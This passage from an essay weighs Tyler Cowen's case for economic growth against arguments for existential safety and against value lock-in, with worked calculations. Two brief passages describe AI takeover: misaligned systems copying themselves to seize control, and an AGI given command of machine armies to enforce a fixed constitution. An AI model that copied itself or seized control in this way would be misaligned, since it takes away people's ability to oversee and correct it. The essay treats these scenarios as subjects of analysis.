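An online *Summary* of Thorstad's models notes that permanently removing every threat would be worth more than anything else people could do. Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that any action today could keep risk extremely low for millions of years. People who think that the risk is high and that safety is overwhelmingly important therefore also have to believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall sharply and stay low, but Thorstad finds little evidence for this.

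His argument helps Cowen because it suggests that people who share Cowen's pessimism should not treat safety as overwhelmingly important, but it doesn't show that growth matters more. A yearly risk of 0.15 percent is about 14 percent a century, which makes the expected future worth about six centuries in the simple model. Halving this century's risk is worth as much as raising well-being by about 8 percent in every later century. If each doubling of income adds only 1 or 2 percent to well-being, as Sumner guessed, matching that would take between four and eight doublings. With Cowen's lower figure of 0.01 percent a year, halving this century's risk is worth only as much as a permanent 0.5 percent rise in well-being. How long civilisation is expected to last makes a large difference, but even the shorter estimate leaves a strong case for safety if anybody knows how to halve the risk.

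### Whether faster growth makes civilisation safer

Cowen's argument about waiting long enough assumes that the yearly risk never falls close to zero. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once received a grant from Emergent Ventures, disagrees with him about this. In his note on a podcast appearance, *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, he lists "what Tyler Cowen gets wrong about the lifespan of civilization" among the topics. A model he developed with the economist Philip Trammell gives a reason to expect a longer future. Cowen linked to the latest version in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), with the comment "Self-recommending".

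*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops the assumption, made in much earlier work, that a society which stopped inventing things would be perfectly safe. A world with nuclear weapons runs some risk every year just because the weapons exist, and better technology may eventually reduce that risk. Suppose people need 200 years to get past a dangerous level of technology, and the risk of collapse is 0.15 percent a year. Their chance of collapse on the way is 26 percent, or 14 percent if they advance twice as fast. If they stop advancing and the annual risk stays the same, they will eventually collapse.

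Despite his doubts about growth as a goal, MacAskill worries that stagnation could leave people stuck at a stage where they know how to engineer a pandemic but not how to stop one.

The second part of the model is that people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, where inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. A larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but a rich enough society "pivots" to safety, so faster growth can mean fewer dangerous years. Economists call the resulting rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which often gets worse as a country industrialises and better once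 it is rich.

If the risk of collapse falls quickly enough, civilisation may never end. If the risk starts at 0.15 percent a year and halves every century, the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite amount. The chance of never collapsing is then about 80 percent, whereas it would be zero if the risk stayed constant.

Some risks come from making an advance, regardless of how long people live with the result. An experiment that might destroy the world is equally dangerous whether it is done this year or in ten years. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speed doesn't change the total risk in such cases. But if doing experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, speed adds to the risk. The safest growth rate is then limited, though still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. 2PM drew the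 bolder lesson that leaders should steer and never slow down. That doesn't follow if growth is already faster than the safest rate.

The favourable result also depends on which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version assumes that all sectors accelerate alike. If weapons advance faster than defences, the result may not hold. Wiblin raised a similar worry in 2018, saying he would rather see institutions catch up with technology than see technology advance faster. Cowen answered that institutions were already catching up. He attributed perhaps one percentage point of the world's recent growth of nearly 5 percent a year to new technology, and most of the rest to better management and institutions, especially in China and India. Such growth could make people rich enough to want safety without creating new dangers, although it also lets more governments afford existing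 dangerous technologies.

The assumption about policy is harder for Cowen to accept. In another write-up of the 2024 results, Aschenbrenner and Trammell say that acceleration could increase the total risk if policy failures are extreme enough. Cowen fears failures of this sort, such as a reckless general, an insane president or a false alarm about incoming missiles. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that states will pay for dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are.

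The model therefore supports Cowen's policy, but for a reason he can't easily adopt. If growth leads to lasting safety, civilisation will probably last far longer than 700 years. Survival then matters much more than the speed of growth, and the main reason to want faster growth is that it makes survival more likely.

### Artificial intelligence

Cowen doubts that people could stop a dangerous technology even if they wanted to. He asked Wiblin to suppose that the world could avoid nuclear destruction only by returning to a simple life like that of Tolkien's hobbits. He said governments would have to become brutally totalitarian to bring that about, and might start the war they were trying to prevent. He preferred making the existing technology safer, for instance by improving warning systems.

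He made a similar argument about artificial intelligence in the St Andrews talk. He could see the case for halting AI if somebody could stop it everywhere, but he said nobody could, because the United Nations is powerless and China would carry on. He thought the real choice was whether the United States or China came first, and he wanted America to go "full steam ahead". He admitted that this was partly loyalty to his own side, though he thought it was also better for the world.

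Cowen was at least fifty times more worried about nuclear war than some effective altruists he knew. He thought the most likely causes were the war in Ukraine and a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan, and he did not think effective altruists had much to add to what foreign policy experts already knew about either. He was also pessimistic about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Even if researchers aligned 97 percent of powerful systems, he said, the remaining 3 percent could copy themselves and take over. He suspected that people who worried publicly about such scenarios had made AI riskier by spreading the idea.

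His pessimism about alignment undermines his case for speed. If a few badly behaved systems could take over the world, an American lead would not protect anyone from American systems. Racing would help only if the United States built safer AI than China, or used its lead to slow down at the dangerous moment, and Cowen argued for neither. The lack of a world government also does not rule out every form of restraint. Cowen had told Wiblin that there was already "a great deal of international cooperation on nuclear weapons", including when the Soviet Union was collapsing and its weapons might have gone astray.

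Cowen has been cautious about how much AI will speed up growth. When Patel asked him in a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether growth might accelerate rapidly, he replied that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", and that Charles Jones did not predict extremely rapid growth either, though Jones thought AI might well raise the rate. Market prices are useful evidence of what investors expect, but those expectations can change quickly.

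Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Over a century, that would make people 63 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, a large gain by the standards of his book. But if AI changes the economy that gradually, the United States would lose little income by finishing a few years behind China, and the case for racing would have to rest on military power.

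## The rival view that lock-in matters most

MacAskill agrees with Cowen that future people count as much as people alive now, but he thinks present actions matter most when they decide something that later becomes very hard to change. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he says people can have this kind of lasting effect either by preventing a catastrophe that would end civilisation or by changing the path civilisation takes while it lasts.

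### What MacAskill means by lock-in

MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time. An EA Forum summary of his book *What We Owe the Future* gives some of his examples. China's Han dynasty entrenched Confucianism for more than a thousand years. Hitler proclaimed a Thousand-Year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. MacAskill also argues that the abolition of slavery may not have been inevitable, and that the world might have ended up with very different values. He compares moral views to molten glass, which people can still shape but which is cooling and may soon set.

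MacAskill's example on Conversations with Tyler was a constitution for the whole world. Cowen had asked what a skilled lawyer could do for effective altruism, and MacAskill suggested that a few lawyers might prepare for the founding of a world government, which he thought could plausibly happen in our lifetimes. The American founders wrote their constitution in about four months, and it has shaped the country ever since. The people who wrote a world constitution would decide who holds power and how hard it is to amend the rules. There would be no foreign country to show that another system works better, or to impose one by force.

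Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* mentions two more of MacAskill's examples: a dominant AI that carries out a fixed set of rules, and an early settlement of space in which the first arrivals write the laws. MacAskill opposes locking in any values, even good ones. In a passage discussed in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded values, but that it would be better to remove the risk entirely. That may be difficult, since a lasting guarantee against lock-in would itself need someone to enforce it.

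### How values could stop changing

Constitutions change partly because the people who wrote them die and their successors read them differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, would remove this source of change. They think AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

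MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It gives the AGI authority over the police and army, which by then consist largely of machines, and the AGI stops anyone from building forces that would disobey. The power keeps copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. If the working version changes as it learns, somebody reloads the original and asks whether its successor is still following the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

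The scheme depends on its first step, giving a very capable AI exactly the goal people intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that. If the attempt failed and the AI took over, its own goals might persist instead.

Many people object that the effects of anything short of extinction will "wash out" over time, since no regime or creed has ever lasted unchanged. MacAskill replies that the main causes of change in history could stop, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. A ruler's death might no longer bring change if a future Stalin could upload his mind and fill the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Children might no longer reject their parents' values if people could design the minds that succeed them. Inventions may eventually stop upsetting the balance of power because there is little left to invent. Rivals might also stop conquering one another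 if defence became so much easier than attack that whoever first claimed a star system could keep it.

A ruler would not need all of this at the start, because ten secure years could be used to secure another twenty, and then forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates, by judgement rather than from a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

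MacAskill's historical evidence shows that rulers often try to entrench their values, but it is less clear that they succeed. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But MacAskill also cites Mary I, who burned Protestants to restore Catholicism in England, where Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. The case for lasting lock-in therefore rests mainly on future technology. Hanson, who agreed with MacAskill about the importance of extinction, complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that the book's discussion of how values might stop changing was muddled. The later essay is more careful and distinguishes a dictator who suppresses every rival from a stable balance in which nobody can dislodge the others.

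### Extinction is permanent too

Extinction resembles lock-in because it is permanent. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that preventing extinction can have effects that don't fade, because extinction could happen in our own time, it would rule out recovery, and people could avert it by acting together.

MacAskill now thinks that other civilisations might replace humanity if it went extinct. In 2022 he told Cowen that this was unlikely because humanity was probably alone in a very large region of space. By 2025 he thought it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. He also put the chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the universe at around 50 percent, even if nothing from Earth did. If such replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction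 might be worth 75 percent less than it first appears. Someone thinking, like Cowen, about the next thousand years can ignore this adjustment, because another intelligent species could take hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

### The exchange over growth

MacAskill brought up growth in the 2022 conversation, while he and Cowen were discussing speculative arguments about the future. He imagined Cowen saying that faster growth would benefit people for many centuries, and replied that growth must plateau, certainly within 10,000 years, whereas a change to civilisation's values or to its chance of surviving "really persists for all time".

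MacAskill then suggested an argument for Cowen's view. Nobody can be certain that growth will stop, and if it continued until the last stars burned out in 100 trillion years, nearly all the value in the future would depend on it. But he rejected this argument as "super brittle" because it relies on a very small chance of an enormous result.

Cowen didn't take up the suggestion. He replied that growth today produces better institutions, which reduce existential risk. Countries with poor growth records, he said, lack the institutions to fight off a real threat to humanity. MacAskill answered that this was a different argument, which would lead him to focus less on growth itself. But he accepted part of it. Growth, democracy, liberalism, trust and cooperation have tended to go together for 200 years, and because the future is so hard to predict, he thought it made sense to keep promoting all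 of them. He compared a targeted effort to improve the long run to trying to beat the stock market. He thought longtermists probably could beat it, but that beyond some point longtermism turns into "building a flourishing society".

That is a substantial concession, though it is a stronger argument for good institutions than for growth. Good institutions may be a cause of growth in rich countries rather than a result of it, in which case a policy that raises growth without improving institutions does nothing for safety. The kind of institution also matters, because a government competent enough to stop a pandemic can still entrench itself. When Cowen listed the best-run places in the world for Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler in 2018, he began with Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959.

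### A break-even calculation

The earlier comparison between advancing progress by ten years and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point can also include lock-in. Suppose the plateau lasts T years, each year on it is worth one unit, and the date civilisation ends is fixed. Reaching the plateau ten years sooner then adds about ten units, and the higher chance of survival adds 0.01T. If some lock-in would halve the value of every year, making it one percentage point less likely adds 0.005T.

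| Change | T = 650 | T = 1,000 | T = 2,000 | T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau ten years sooner | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Survival one point more likely | 6.5 | 10 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Lock-in one point less likely | 3.25 | 5 | 10 | 5,000 |

With a horizon of 650 years, which is close to what some of Cowen's remarks suggest, faster progress is worth more than either improving survival or preventing the lock-in. Survival is worth more than faster progress once the horizon passes 1,000 years, and preventing the lock-in is worth more once it passes 2,000. As in Applied Divinity Studies' example, a small chance of a very long future changes the result. If there is a 1 percent chance that the horizon is a million years and otherwise it is 650, the extra percentage point of survival is worth about 106 units and the reduced chance of lock-in about 53.

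The calculation leaves out cost, which could reverse any of these results. At 2 percent growth, reaching every later stage ten years sooner means making the whole world 22 percent richer than it would have been and keeping it that much richer until the plateau. Ord thinks that advancing all kinds of progress by even one year might take an effort comparable to everybody alive working for a year. Nobody knows how much it would cost to raise the chance of survival by a percentage point either. But suppose the same money could advance progress by a week or raise the chance of survival by one part in ten thousand. Even with a horizon of 650 years, the safety project would be worth about 24 days of progress, more than three times as much.

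We can also only guess how bad a lock-in would be. If the entrenched values were so cruel that the future was worse than no future at all, preventing them would be worth more than preventing extinction. An attempt to prevent lock-in could also backfire by helping the wrong people entrench themselves. It is harder to imagine an attempt to stop an asteroid backfiring in a similar way.

### When progress brings the end closer

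The calculation also assumes that faster progress leaves the end date alone. Ord examined what happens if it doesn't. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and d the number of years by which all progress moves forward. If the end date is fixed, because the sun burns out or an asteroid arrives, the gain is roughly

(v₁ − v₀) × d

If progress is advanced by d years, civilisation skips d years at today's standard and gets d extra years at the final standard. The formula does not include the length of the future, which is why growth does so badly in the right-hand column of the table. Ord calculates that with a million-year future and a long plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival.

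If progress also brings the end forward by d years, the result is −v₀ × d. People reach the good years sooner but get no more of them, and they lose d years at today's standard. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

Ord says economists seldom notice the problem because they usually assume that progress continues for ever or give later well-being less weight. An impatient society could still prefer to have the good years early, even if that meant having fewer. Cowen can't use that defence, since he rejects discounting well-being.

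Which formula applies to Cowen depends on why he expects civilisation to end. He often describes war as a small risk that recurs every year, and faster growth would not make the end come sooner if that were the cause. But he also fears that weapons of mass destruction will become cheap, and faster progress would make that happen sooner. Ord says he isn't arguing against progress. He allows that advancing it might avoid some of the danger, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner model. But he thinks advocates have to show this, and that it may be better to speed up only some kinds of progress, such as better institutions or defences, and perhaps to delay others.

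A permanent increase in the speed of progress could do more good than a one-time advance, because its effects keep growing. Ord doubts that many such increases are possible. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet, which people seem to have invented just once, is a better candidate for a permanent increase. The same test applies to MacAskill's proposals, since improving a society's values has no permanent effect if those values would have improved anyway.

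### Recognising a decisive moment

Cowen asked MacAskill whether people ever know that they are living at an especially influential time, and how many people in 1720 were saying that they were on the cusp of an Industrial Revolution. MacAskill had already brought up the early Christians, who expected the kingdom of God within a generation or two. Cowen replied that the early Christians really were living at such a time, because Christianity became a foundation of Western prosperity, and MacAskill agreed but said it was not for the reasons they thought.

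MacAskill's counterexample was the American founders. John Adams wrote that the country's institutions might not wear out for thousands of years, and that if they started out wrong, only an accident would correct them. MacAskill thinks Adams may yet be proved right. If the United States leads in advanced AI and builds its liberal principles into institutions that AI enforces, the founders will have shaped the very long run roughly as they wished.

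The founders had an advantage over the people of 1720 because they were writing a constitution, which was meant to last. The Industrial Revolution came from thousands of uncoordinated decisions. A deliberate lock-in, such as a world constitution, should therefore be easier to recognise than a change in the economy. But this supports MacAskill only to a limited extent, because many people, including Hitler, have wrongly believed they were founding something permanent. MacAskill also thinks the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent, and that point would be much harder to spot.

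MacAskill admitted that in a hundred years people might well see today's fears about AI and biological weapons the way he sees John Stuart Mill's fear that Britain would run out of coal. He took this as a reason to do things that would help in many possible futures, such as increasing the number of careful and altruistic thinkers. Cowen added that nobody he knew could predict foreign policy even two years ahead. By this stage their practical advice was similar. MacAskill still had an argument that the present is unusual, because technology has changed quickly for only about 200 years and can't keep doing so for long. That is good evidence that this is an influential period, but not a guide to what people should do about it.

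### Double or nothing

Cowen has a deeper objection to calculations in which a million years of future value outweigh everything else. He asked MacAskill to imagine a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and its whole future, and a 49 percent chance of destroying both. The bet raises expected value by 2 percent, so someone who maximises expected value should accept it every time it is offered. After ten rounds the expected value is 22 percent higher, but the chance that anything still exists is about 0.1 percent.

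Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major funder of effective altruism, had told Cowen he would take the bet. Cowen would not, and had already turned it down in Cato Unbound in 2019, saying he did not believe in maximising the expected value of civilisation. MacAskill didn't want to take it either, though he found it hard to say why, since refusing seems to imply that the future is already nearly as good as it could be. When he said he would need better odds, Cowen offered him 90 to 10, played 200 times, which leaves about one chance in 1.4 billion of surviving.

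Cowen sees this as one of several signs that utilitarian reasoning works only at a medium scale. It is useful for judging rent control or tariffs, but at the largest scale it leads to Pascal's wager or to the repugnant conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that a world of wonderful lives is worse than a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living. Cowen thinks people can't escape some partiality towards their own kind and should stop trying to calculate at the largest scale.

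MacAskill asked where the calculations should stop. Most people agree that saving ten lives is better than saving one. If that reasoning fails for large numbers, does it fail at a thousand lives, a million or a billion? He preferred to blame tiny probabilities of enormous rewards. Cowen pointed out that the repugnant conclusion involves no probabilities. MacAskill replied that every moral theory has to say when it is good to create new people, and that philosophers have proved that every available answer has unwelcome implications. He thought Cowen would have to give up moral consistency altogether.

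MacAskill is right that Cowen's cut-off is arbitrary, but MacAskill has one too. He ignores infinite rewards, and he dismissed the possibility of 100 trillion years of growth because it was so unlikely. More importantly, the case against growth mostly doesn't need such extreme numbers. In the calculation above, safety overtakes growth at 1,000 years, and Cowen has defended growth by pointing to its benefits over 10,000. A one-point change in the chance of survival isn't a tiny probability either. Cowen's refusal of the bet also supports the case for safety, because someone who won't risk everything for a slightly better average should be willing to give up some growth to be safer.

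### Who is ahead when things become fixed

Growth may have a permanent effect if it decides who holds power when a lock-in happens. A country that grows one percentage point faster than its rival for 50 years, from the same starting point, ends up 63 percent richer. A later plateau would eventually erase that lead. But if the two countries were competing to write a world constitution in year 50, the richer one might win, and the result could last long after their incomes became equal. Cowen made a short-run version of this point when he told Wiblin that a society that stays poor will be taken over, probably by somebody nasty.

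This also made Wiblin's question about Soviet growth under Stalin difficult. Cowen credited that growth with the defeat of the Nazis and with moving talented people into cities and schools. He said his father-in-law, who lived through the period, had a better life because of it. Wiblin suggested that once nuclear weapons existed, it might have been safer for one country to dominate the world and keep the peace permanently. Cowen pointed out that the only two uses of nuclear weapons in war came when just one country had them.

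Wiblin's proposal would itself have been a lock-in, and its value would have depended on which country was in charge. In the Soviet case, Stalin died in 1953 and his successors abandoned some of his policies. If he had been able to copy himself with the technology MacAskill describes, the growth that saved the country from Hitler might have made his rule permanent.

Cowen says he takes the whole world as the relevant moral unit, which implies that an extra percentage point of growth counts the same in a dictatorship as anywhere else. That is no longer true once lock-in is possible. MacAskill expects that very rapid AI-driven growth could turn even a small lead into a decisive one, and says that whether the United States or China came to dominate could affect the value of the future for as long as it lasts. This gives a free country a strong reason to grow faster than its rivals, but it gives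 every other country the same reason. Ideas also spread, so much of what one country discovers will make its rivals richer too.
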